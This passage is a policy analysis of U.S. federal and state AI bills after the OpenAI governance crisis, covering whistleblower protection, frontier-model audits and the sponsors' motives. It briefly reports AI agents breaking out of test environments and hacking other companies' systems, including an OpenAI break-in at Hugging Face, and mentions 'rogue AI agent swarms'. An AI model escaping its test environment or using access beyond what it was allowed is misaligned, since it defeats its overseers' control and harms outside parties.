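Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also told the council that AI was already improving people's lives and that they were focused on safety. According to Fortune, they could not say how large the risk was. They may not have been evading the question, since Kokotajlo had just argued that the science is too weak for anyone to be confident. But the answer was awkward for companies that were asking the public to trust their judgment about when a model is safe to release.

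Neither news report mentions the 2023 firing or the exit agreements. Kokotajlo had risked his equity to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, and by October 2026 he was using that right mainly to talk about what the company's AI agents had done that summer.

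## Federal bills that took up the insiders' demands

In May 2025, nine months after he wrote to Altman about OpenAI's secrecy agreements, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It follows the insiders' demands more closely than any other federal bill. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists six original sponsors, most of whom already knew the OpenAI dispute well. Grassley and Schatz had written to Altman in the summer of 2024, and Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar had questioned Toner, Saunders and the other witnesses that September. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had done neither. BillTrack50 lists a seventh sponsor, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who joined later.

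Senator Chuck Grassley's staff made the connection to OpenAI themselves, in a background note to their announcement that cited his letter to Altman about "the alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs" (nondisclosure agreements). In a later statement, his office blamed AI companies in general for agreements that discourage employees from going to the government. Both statements were about contracts and do not seem to have mentioned the 2023 firing.

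### What the bill covers

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Their employer does not have to be an AI company, so a nurse who reports a dangerous diagnostic system could qualify as well as an OpenAI researcher. SB 53, by contrast, covers only risk and safety staff. Under Grassley's bill, a person may report any of the following:

- a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
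- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

The person needs only a reasonable belief that one of these has happened. The second item matters most to the insiders because it covers dangers that break no law. The third fits Saunders's testimony that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4, but the drafters may not have had him in mind, since worry about foreign theft was common in Congress.

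The federal bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The paper notes that California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold, since the risk must be catastrophic. An engineer in Texas could therefore report a smaller danger under the federal bill than her colleague in San Francisco can under state law.

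The bill's list of permitted recipients includes the attorney general, regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, and any colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. It leaves out journalists and outside researchers. The bill would not provide the freedom to raise concerns in public sought in the June 2024 open letter.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, she could sue for a jury trial in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages including her legal costs.

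No contract could take these rights away, including an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration. If the bill had been law in 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement could not have stopped Kokotajlo from telling a senator about a serious danger, though it could still have kept him from telling the New York Times.

### A skipped test that no law requires

Suppose a company plans to test whether its new model can help people make a biological weapon, but managers cancel the test to meet the launch date. No federal law requires the test. A researcher tells a senator what happened, and the company fires her.

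She is an employee and a senator is a permitted recipient, so the first two steps are easy. But she cannot point to a breach of federal law, so she has to rely on the clause about danger. For that, she must reasonably believe that a substantial and specific danger existed and that the company failed to respond to it properly.

Her case is strong if an earlier version of the model had already given a tester usable instructions for growing a pathogen. She can name the danger, and cancelling the follow-up test looks like a failure to respond to it. Her case is much weaker if nobody had run such a test before. She then knows only that the company hasn't found out whether the model can give such instructions, and its lawyers could say that she reported a gap in its knowledge rather than a danger. The bill would therefore protect her least when her employer has avoided collecting evidence.

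The words about failing to respond are also a problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the whistleblower group AIWI, found no precedent for them in federal whistleblower law. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost anything it did and argue that the worker had no protection. The company in the example might say that it had installed a filter to block questions about pathogens. A court would then have to decide whether the filter was good enough, which is the question the researcher wanted someone to examine. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, and they seem right. Keeping it might discourage reports about dangers that a company is already handling well, but protecting the people who make those reports would do little harm.

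SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety plans. If a federal law did the same, and her company's plan promised the test, she could use the first item on the list in Grassley's bill. SB 53 itself would not help her, because that item covers only breaches of federal law. A worker who told Congress that her employer had broken the Californian law would still have to prove a danger.

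A fired worker would also have to show why the company dismissed her. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the decision and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Once a worker shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, Grassley's bill, like SB 53, puts the burden of proof on her employer. Gitau and colleagues propose a stronger rule that would presume retaliation whenever the punishment comes within 90 days of a report.

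### Gaps in the protection

OpenAI and its competitors bring in outside groups such as METR to test their models. Researchers at these groups are among the people most likely to see a safety failure, but they have no employment contract with the developer. As Gitau and colleagues read the bill, a tester who found that a developer had hidden bad results would have no protection against that developer.

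Congress made the same mistake with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected staff who report fraud at public companies. The Labor Department read the law narrowly, and over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints failed, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. The two senators who had written the law's whistleblower section, one of them Grassley, protested, and Congress fixed the problem in 2010.

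The bill would have covered the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026, as employees. But the disputed chats were with a researcher at Redwood, and the bill's list of recipients does not include private research groups.

The bill is also vague about shares, though losing them was the main threat in the exit agreements. It forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which probably covers shutting a former employee out of share sales, as Schatz and his colleagues had feared. But its remedies do not mention equity. A court could order a company to return someone's shares as "any other appropriate remedy", but the bill guarantees doubling only for back pay, which would have mattered less to Kokotajlo than his shares.

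Finally, the bill makes silencing clauses unenforceable but doesn't forbid companies to write them, so an employee who has never read the statute may see a frightening contract and stay quiet. SB 53 does better because it bans the contract itself. Gitau and colleagues would add a similar ban, based on the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked in their 2024 complaint.

### Stuck in committee

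Twenty-two groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican whose Senate committee has the bill, asking him to support it. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no action on the bill since the day Grassley introduced it. That month he and Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

Neither the Senate bill nor its House companion, H.R. 3460, appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends at the start of January 2027 dies, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

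Even groups that support whistleblower protection have put other measures first. In 2025 the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, praised Grassley's bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025). In September 2026 the group and its allies wrote to Senate leaders with their minimum demands for a federal AI law: binding government standards, independent evaluations and room for stronger state laws. They cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) listed whistleblower protection among the measures outside that minimum. That order is defensible, since a whistleblower needs someone with the power to act on what she reports. It also helps explain why a bill with sponsors from both parties can go a year and a half without advancing.

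### Blumenthal and Hawley's plan from before the firing

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework for an AI law in September 2023, about ten weeks before OpenAI's board removed Altman. They wanted companies that build powerful general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body, and named GPT-4 as an example of such a model. To keep its licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit the company, and people harmed by AI could sue.

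The framework was based more on Altman's call for licences that May than on any scandal at his company, and it did not include whistleblower protection.

Two years later they introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, dated 29 September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The program would offer standardised and classified tests of how likely an AI system is to cause an incident, such as escaping its developer's control. Companies would have to take part before deploying their most advanced systems or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

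| | Framework, September 2023 | Bill, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An outline of principles | Legislative text |
| Who is in charge | A new independent body | The Energy Department |
| What a company needs | A licence, with conditions | To take part in government testing |
| Liability | A right to sue for harm | Not part of the testing program |
| Whistleblowers | Not included | Not part of the testing program |

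The 2025 bill is narrower but easier to put into practice, because the Energy Department already runs laboratories that handle nuclear secrets. However, a test is weaker than a licence because it mainly gives the government information about a system, whereas a licensing body can refuse permission.

The hearing with OpenAI's former insiders fell halfway between these two proposals. Saunders asked for independent oversight, but the senators later dropped the independent body they had already proposed. National politics explains that better than his testimony does. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government turned against strict AI rules over those years because it feared they would slow development.

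In September 2026, Blumenthal and Hawley were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI legislation, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### The frontier AI bills of 2026

Whistleblower protections were briefly part of a much larger bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft took material, including whistleblower protections, from several existing bipartisan bills. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

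On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The new bill appears to leave out the draft's whistleblower section. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), an admiring post on the forum LessWrong, lists what the bill kept from the draft, and whistleblower protection is not on the list.

Two more proposals followed in the autumn. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline and then a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Trahan had meanwhile revised FRONTIER, but Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models,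 and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Whistleblowers | Outside checks | Company governance | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Apparently left out | Yearly audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Auditors assess internal controls | No apparent reference |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | Independent verifiers; approval before release | None reported | None reported |
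| SAFE AI Act draft | None reported | Government evaluators inside companies | None reported | An indirect reference to the 2026 incidents |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill. It would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. SAFE has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

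Its sponsors had the events of summer 2026 in mind. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She named no company, though OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fits the description. The OpenAI hack more directly prompted another House bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

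### Trahan's letter and Trahan's bill

Trahan is the clearest personal link between the 2024 letters and the 2026 bills. The July text of U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would entitle the government to some of what she had asked Altman for.

In 2024 she and Warren asked for a list of every time a product had bypassed OpenAI's safety reviews. They also asked who could veto a launch and whether the AI Safety Institute could stop a release. The bill addresses similar concerns. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an independent auditor each year to report any significant departures. The auditor would also assess whether the managers responsible for the framework have real authority. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

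Developers would also have to publish a report with each new model, giving the results of its risk assessments and describing how far outsiders took part. A company that knowingly made a false statement in a report would commit an offence. These reports would make Altman's assurance about "extensive testing" much easier to check. The penalty could reach $1 million a day per violation, so a company that ignored its framework for a month might owe $30 million. OpenAI could afford that, but it is far above the maximum in the state laws.

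Other requests from 2024 are missing. The audit and reporting rules would not reveal how many staff had used the hotline or what had happened to them. They would also do little about Altman's investments. Privately held developers would have to name anyone who owns 5 percent or more of them, but that disclosure would not cover the source of the conflict at OpenAI, which was its chief executive's stakes in other companies, such as Altman's third of Helion.

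Trahan had reasons to back the bill that were more recent than the letter. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces a change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trahan said Mythos moved her to back the draft that FRONTIER came from. Much of the bill also resembles California and New York laws, so she and Obernolte had closer models to copy than her own questions.

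Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July version left dangerous release decisions with developers. That is slightly unfair, since the secretary could suspend a model, but this power applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. A merely reckless launch, such as the one GPT-4o's critics described, would not meet that test. The group had a stronger objection about timing, warning that the market for private verifiers would take years to develop while the bill would have overridden state laws at once. Trahan's revision removes the immediate override of state laws.

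### No federal rule for the boardroom

None of these bills is known to regulate how an AI company forms its board or how the board may remove a chief executive. FRONTIER comes closest. It would require a developer to describe the "internal governance practices" that make it follow its safety framework, and the largest developers would have to let licensed verifiers assess those practices. A verifier could report that a safety committee has no real power, but it could not give the committee power and would have no say over who sits on the board.

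Part of the reason is that states, especially Delaware, write most American company law. But after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires companies listed on a stock exchange to have an audit committee of independent directors, with an anonymous channel for staff complaints about accounting. OpenAI will have to follow that rule if it sells shares to the public. Congress could write a similar rule for safety, so that reports of a skipped safety review reach independent directors without passing through the chief executive.

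Such a rule would have helped Toner and her colleagues learn what was going on, but it would not have stopped the staff from threatening to leave once the board acted. A law against hiring those employees away would punish workers for a dispute between executives. Lawmakers may have ignored the old board's problem because they had no good remedy for it.

### The case for voluntary steps

For most of this period the federal government did not want new AI rules. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that the White House still resisted them in a policy framework from early 2026. Opponents usually argue that rules slow American companies while China catches up, and that Congress will write them badly because the technology changes every few months.

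After the Hugging Face breach, the administration pursued agreements rather than legislation. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Six companies, including OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

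The best argument for the accord is its speed. In September 2024, Toner asked the Senate for independent audits, and Congress still hasn't required them. The accord calls for auditors within about three months of its signing. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act now, most of its terms would not apply until the middle of 2028.

The timetable shows signs of haste, however. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the first auditors may start work without knowing what they are supposed to measure. Participation is also voluntary, and companies can withdraw. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power was voluntary too, and the company later said it had meant a less demanding commitment.

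Schiff argued against relying on such promises by pointing to social media. He wrote in September that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves there and had failed (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI firms, which he credited to the debate among the companies, and wanted to make them compulsory for all AI firms.

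By then, few of his colleagues disagreed publicly, but nothing passed. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Senators said none of the leading AI bills was moving, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

### OpenAI's changing position

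OpenAI asked for regulation early, became less supportive of it, and then asked for it again. Altman called for licences in 2023, the company later opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman warned senators that rules could slow the industry.

OpenAI changed course in 2026. It published a blueprint for federal law, and in September it asked Congress to require the incident reports that Casar's group had wanted from it. In early December, Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

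This is a real change, but the new position is weaker than Altman's first one. OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation compulsory without letting the evaluators block a release, whereas a government could refuse to grant the licence Altman had proposed three years earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appears to be a marked-up copy of the blueprint. It questions the plan to build a private industry of assessors for only about five leading companies, when government testers might be faster and more independent. It also notes that liability for severe harm, which would give the rest of the plan some force, is covered by a single principle with no workable standard.

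Anthropic's support for regulation, like OpenAI's, looks weaker on closer inspection. The company circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop.

A company can have honest reasons to want clear national rules. One federal law is cheaper to follow than several state laws, and a developer that spends money on safety has good reason to want its competitors to do the same. The test of its support is whether it will accept a rule that can stop its own product. By that test, OpenAI's blueprint proposes less than any of the three bills now before Congress.

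## Whether the crisis moved any law

Several AI bills followed the OpenAI crisis, and some of their sponsors had written to Altman or questioned his former colleagues. That doesn't prove the crisis changed any of the bills. Lawmakers had other reasons to act on AI, and a politician can cite a scandal to support a bill whose contents would have been the same without it.

### Focusing events and policy windows

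Political scientists have studied whether crises change laws for decades, mostly by looking at disasters. In a 1984 book, John Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems that people want fixed, solutions that experts and campaigners have already drafted, and politics, meaning who holds office and what the public will support. When someone joins the three, a new law becomes possible for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. He used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem.

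Thomas Birkland later narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition of a potential focusing event: a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals a possible harm to it, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether lawmakers will respond.

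Lawmakers respond to crises in very different ways. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 put the dangers of oil shipping high on the agenda and broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act a year later. The attacks of 11 September 2001 added support for existing proposals. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that the American right had wanted many parts of the Patriot Act for years. School shootings get a great deal of attention but seldom change policy, so a politician who mentions one may be doing so only for rhetorical effect.

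An event's influence is also easy to overstate. Birkland cites research showing that the nuclear industry's political support had collapsed by 1974, though many people believe that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 ended the growth of nuclear power in America.

The 2023 firing fits most of his definition. It was sudden and rare, and everyone heard about it at once. It fits less well on harm, because ChatGPT kept working and nobody outside the company was obviously worse off. The exit agreements were less dramatic, but they threatened an identifiable group of people, in writing, with the loss of their shares. They also became public within weeks of the open letter and the complaint to the SEC. That timing may have mattered, because DeLeo and colleagues report that policy windows tend to open after several related events rather than a single one.

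### Four tests

Four questions help to separate influence from decoration:

1. Did the proposal exist before the crisis?
2. Do its sponsors name OpenAI?
3. Does its text answer one of the four complaints?
4. Would another cause explain it just as well?

In the table, "prompted" means the proposal would probably not have appeared when it did without the crisis. "Strengthened" means the crisis probably changed the text of a proposal that had other origins. "Merely illustrated" means supporters used the crisis as an example and the text stayed the same.

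| Proposal | Existed before? | Sponsors name OpenAI? | Answers a complaint? | Another cause as good? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Yes | Yes, but for GPT-4 | Partly: safety work | Yes: ChatGPT | Merely illustrated |
| Federal whistleblower bill | No | Yes | Yes: silenced staff | Only in part: older campaigns | Prompted |
| SB 1047 | Before the exit agreements came out, but not before the firing | Committee staff quoted its insiders | Yes: safety work and silenced staff | Yes for testing, no for the wider staff protection | Strengthened |
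| SB 53 | Grew out of SB 1047 | Yes, as a good example | Yes: silenced staff; partly safety work | For most of it: the veto and Newsom's experts | Strengthened, slightly |
| RAISE Act | No | Unclear | Partly: safety work | Yes: general worry about AI risk | Unaffected |
| AB 501 | No | It was the obvious target | Yes: the charity's purpose | Yes: the conversion plan | Unaffected |
| Federal frontier bills of 2026 | No | They point to newer events | Partly: safety work | Yes: the incidents of 2026 | Unaffected |

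The evidence that the crisis influenced a bill is strongest for SB 1047. The bill's first text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dates from 7 February and already had a whistleblower clause, so OpenAI's exit agreements can explain only the clause's later expansion. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), that expansion followed a recommendation the Assembly's privacy committee made in June, shortly after the exit agreements and the open letter became public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive nondisclosure agreements.

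Legislators rarely attribute a particular amendment to a particular complaint, so this is about as direct as evidence of influence gets. The amendment never took effect, because Newsom vetoed the whole bill, including its staff protections, as Broad-Cavanagh (2024) pointed out in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*.

It is less certain that the crisis prompted the federal whistleblower bill. Grassley's staff cited his letter to OpenAI as background. His office also announced the support of 22 groups, which wrote of disclosures about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", the argument insiders had made in June 2024. *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*, published by the campaigners' own news site, Whistleblower Network News, made the same connection by listing the open letter and the SEC complaint as the events that came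 before the bill. But nobody has published an early draft or a memo showing when Grassley decided to write it.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which proposed licensing AI companies, provides something close to a natural test of whether the crisis moved any law. When the senators announced it on 8 September 2023, Blumenthal said he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). OpenAI's board fired Altman during that period, so the senators already had a plan to advance if the firing increased support for licensing. Their next comparable bill came almost two years later and left licensing out.

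OpenAI's conversion plan of December 2024, rather than the governance crisis, clearly prompted AB 501. The firing may have contributed to that plan by showing investors that a nonprofit board could put their money at risk, but there is no sign that Papan had this in mind.

### Other causes

ChatGPT accounts for more of this legislation than the crisis does. OpenAI released it in November 2022, a year before the firing, and every legislator then had to have a view on AI. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the senators' framework was aimed at models like GPT-4. In Sacramento, the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 opens with the insiders' letter but also quotes two earlier ones, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement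 on extinction. The committee could have justified the bill's testing rules from those two letters alone, but protection against punitive contracts would have been harder to justify that way.

Federal and state lawmakers in both parties regretted not regulating social media sooner. At the September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal recalled how Congress had let social media companies grow without rules and acted only once the harm was obvious, Princeton CITP reported. In his statement supporting SB 1047, Wiener referred to "hard lessons learned over the last decade" from the unchecked growth of new technology. This regret probably made lawmakers willing to regulate early, but it doesn't explain any particular clause well, because they had felt it for years before the crisis and still felt it afterwards.

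The older whistleblower campaigns are the strongest alternative explanation for the one federal bill that the crisis seems to have prompted. Grassley has worked on whistleblower protection since at least 1986, when he helped to modernise the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. According to Princeton CITP, Congress protected whistleblowers in nuclear energy in 1978, at airlines in 2000 and on Wall Street in 2010. California had its own campaign. Its Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, lets workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Ifeoma Ozoma, who wrote a handbook for technology whistleblowers, co-sponsored the Act.

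These campaigns explain very well the form of Grassley's bill, which his office said "merges existing AI and whistleblower protection laws". They don't explain as well why he turned to AI companies in 2024, since he told an interviewer that the whistleblowers he deals with are "most often in government". That summer his office obtained the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, and within weeks he wrote to Altman. The most likely explanation is that he already had the remedy and found a problem it could address in OpenAI's contracts. Kingdon thought most policy windows work this way.

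By the autumn of 2026, newer events had largely replaced the crisis as a reason to legislate. Solender reported that when Blumenthal and Hawley pressed for a vote on their bill that September, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. He also counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after current and former staff at Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. The dates also fit this explanation. In his earlier research, Birkland looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, though he accepts that some last longer. Grassley's bill and SB 53 fall within two years of the exit agreements becoming public, but the frontier bills of July 2026 and later do not.

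Even the newer events, including a break-in that OpenAI had admitted, had not led to a federal law by early December, so it is not surprising that the 2023 boardroom fight hadn't either. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reported that OpenAI favoured talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself.

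### What people took the crisis to prove

Birkland now argues that large events become symbols that people interpret to suit their goals. He used to think that a focusing event made the causes of a problem clearer. People have drawn, or could draw, at least four lessons from the OpenAI crisis.

Toner, Saunders and Kokotajlo have all argued that the crisis shows the need for binding rules. Kokotajlo told CalMatters that with money, power and reputation at stake, he didn't think the company should be "trusted to follow their own procedures". Wiener reached the same conclusion without relying on the firing. He told legislators that nobody knows who will run these companies in a year or in five, or what pressure for profit they will face. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind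 and Meta also backed SB 1047.

The record supports them up to a point. OpenAI had a nonprofit board with full legal authority, a joint safety board with Microsoft and a public promise of computing power, and none of the three worked as outsiders had reason to expect. This is evidence that internal safeguards failed, but not that a particular law would have done better. Kokotajlo said that SB 1047 would have either prevented the test in India or led an employee to report it promptly. It probably would have done neither, because the model was too small for the bill to cover.

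No lawmaker seems to have argued that the crisis justifies **only narrow protection for staff**, though Grassley's actions come closest to that position. Sophie Luskin, who studies whistleblowing at Princeton, argues more mildly in an article for the university's technology policy centre that staff protection can fill the gap while other regulation lags behind. She notes that whistleblowers' tips accounted for around 70 percent of the civil money the United States recovered in fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, nearly $53 billion.

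That figure is impressive, but fraud was already illegal, and the government often pays people who report it. Grassley's bill offers no rewards, and there are far fewer rules that AI staff could report a company for breaking. Luskin's proposal would partly solve this by also protecting employees who report that a company has broken its own safety procedures. It might have covered complaints about the rushed tests of GPT-4o, but it would still leave companies free to write weak procedures. By September 2026, even Kokotajlo had signed the Americans for Responsible Innovation letter that left whistleblower protection out of its minimum demands.

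One possible view is that the crisis was one company's personnel dispute and proves little. This view has no obvious champion in Congress or the state legislatures, but it is partly right about the firing. The events of that November don't prove that AI is dangerous. WilmerHale found a breakdown of trust and no concern about product safety, and Toner testified that there was no single cause.

The crisis involved more than a quarrel between individuals. The exit agreement was the company's contract for departing staff. Mitchell and Harris described safety teams with little power at Google and Meta. Even the firing was not purely personal, since the directors also distrusted what Altman told them about safety reviews.

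**The board's defeat does not appear to have damaged safety advocates' credibility with lawmakers.** The directors stood for caution, failed to explain themselves and lost within five days, so lawmakers might have concluded that people who worry about AI are unserious. Nobody in office appears to have said so on the record, and the California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024, six months after the firing. Four months later Blumenthal and Hawley invited Toner to testify and treated her as an authority. Meta, Google and a group of more than 130 startup founders attacked SB 1047 in letters, but their reported arguments concerned innovation and liability, not OpenAI's board.

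Some evidence does suggest that the crisis made lawmakers respect safety advocates less. Senators gave Altman a friendly hearing in May 2025, and the sponsors of SB 53 praised OpenAI's internal processes that year without mentioning the crisis. The sponsors may have thought the story would hurt them. The simpler explanations are that Washington had turned against regulation and that the sponsors wanted their bill to look modest. Any loss of respect looks small from the public record, but it would be hard to detect, because lawmakers who had stopped listening to safety advocates would not necessarily say so.

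### Why silenced staff left a clearer mark than the board

The complaint that staff were silenced affected bills more than the complaint that the board could not oversee the chief executive. The federal whistleblower bill, the widened clause in SB 1047 and SB 53's ban on contracts that silence staff all match the first complaint. Lawmakers or their staff linked two of the three to restrictive agreements at AI companies. None of the seven proposals in the table is known to help a board uphold its dismissal of a chief executive.

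SB 53 comes closest to showing the crisis's influence on legislation. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts let board members and corporate officers qualify as whistleblowers, but the final amendment limited the protection to employees. Under the early wording, a director in Toner's position might have had legal protection for telling the attorney general that a chief executive had misled the board about a safety review, though this would not have prevented the chief executive's reinstatement.

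Part of the reason is that campaigners had a ready-made remedy for silenced staff. Congress had written whistleblower laws for other industries, and California had already restricted secrecy agreements. No one had a comparable draft for a nonprofit board whose employees threaten to leave. The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis shows that two of the three groups that sponsored SB 1047, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The same people could therefore carry the staff protections from one bill to the next.

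Legislatures also tend to act on the parts of a problem they know how to address. After the Columbine school shooting, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and much else. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, because it could legislate on those. State law largely governs company boards, so the firing was an unpromising subject for a federal bill.

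Whistleblower protections also met weaker opposition. The Markup found that the large technology companies had said little about SB 1047's whistleblower section, even in their long letters against the bill. Such protections have almost no effect on a company until someone reports the company, whereas a rule about who controls the board would affect every investor immediately.

Safety laws often include a whistleblower section, so the presence of one doesn't show that the OpenAI crisis influenced a law. The crisis's influence shows only in two details: protection for warnings about dangers as well as violations, and the word "contract" in SB 53. Of the three staff protections, only SB 53's is in force, and it leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press.
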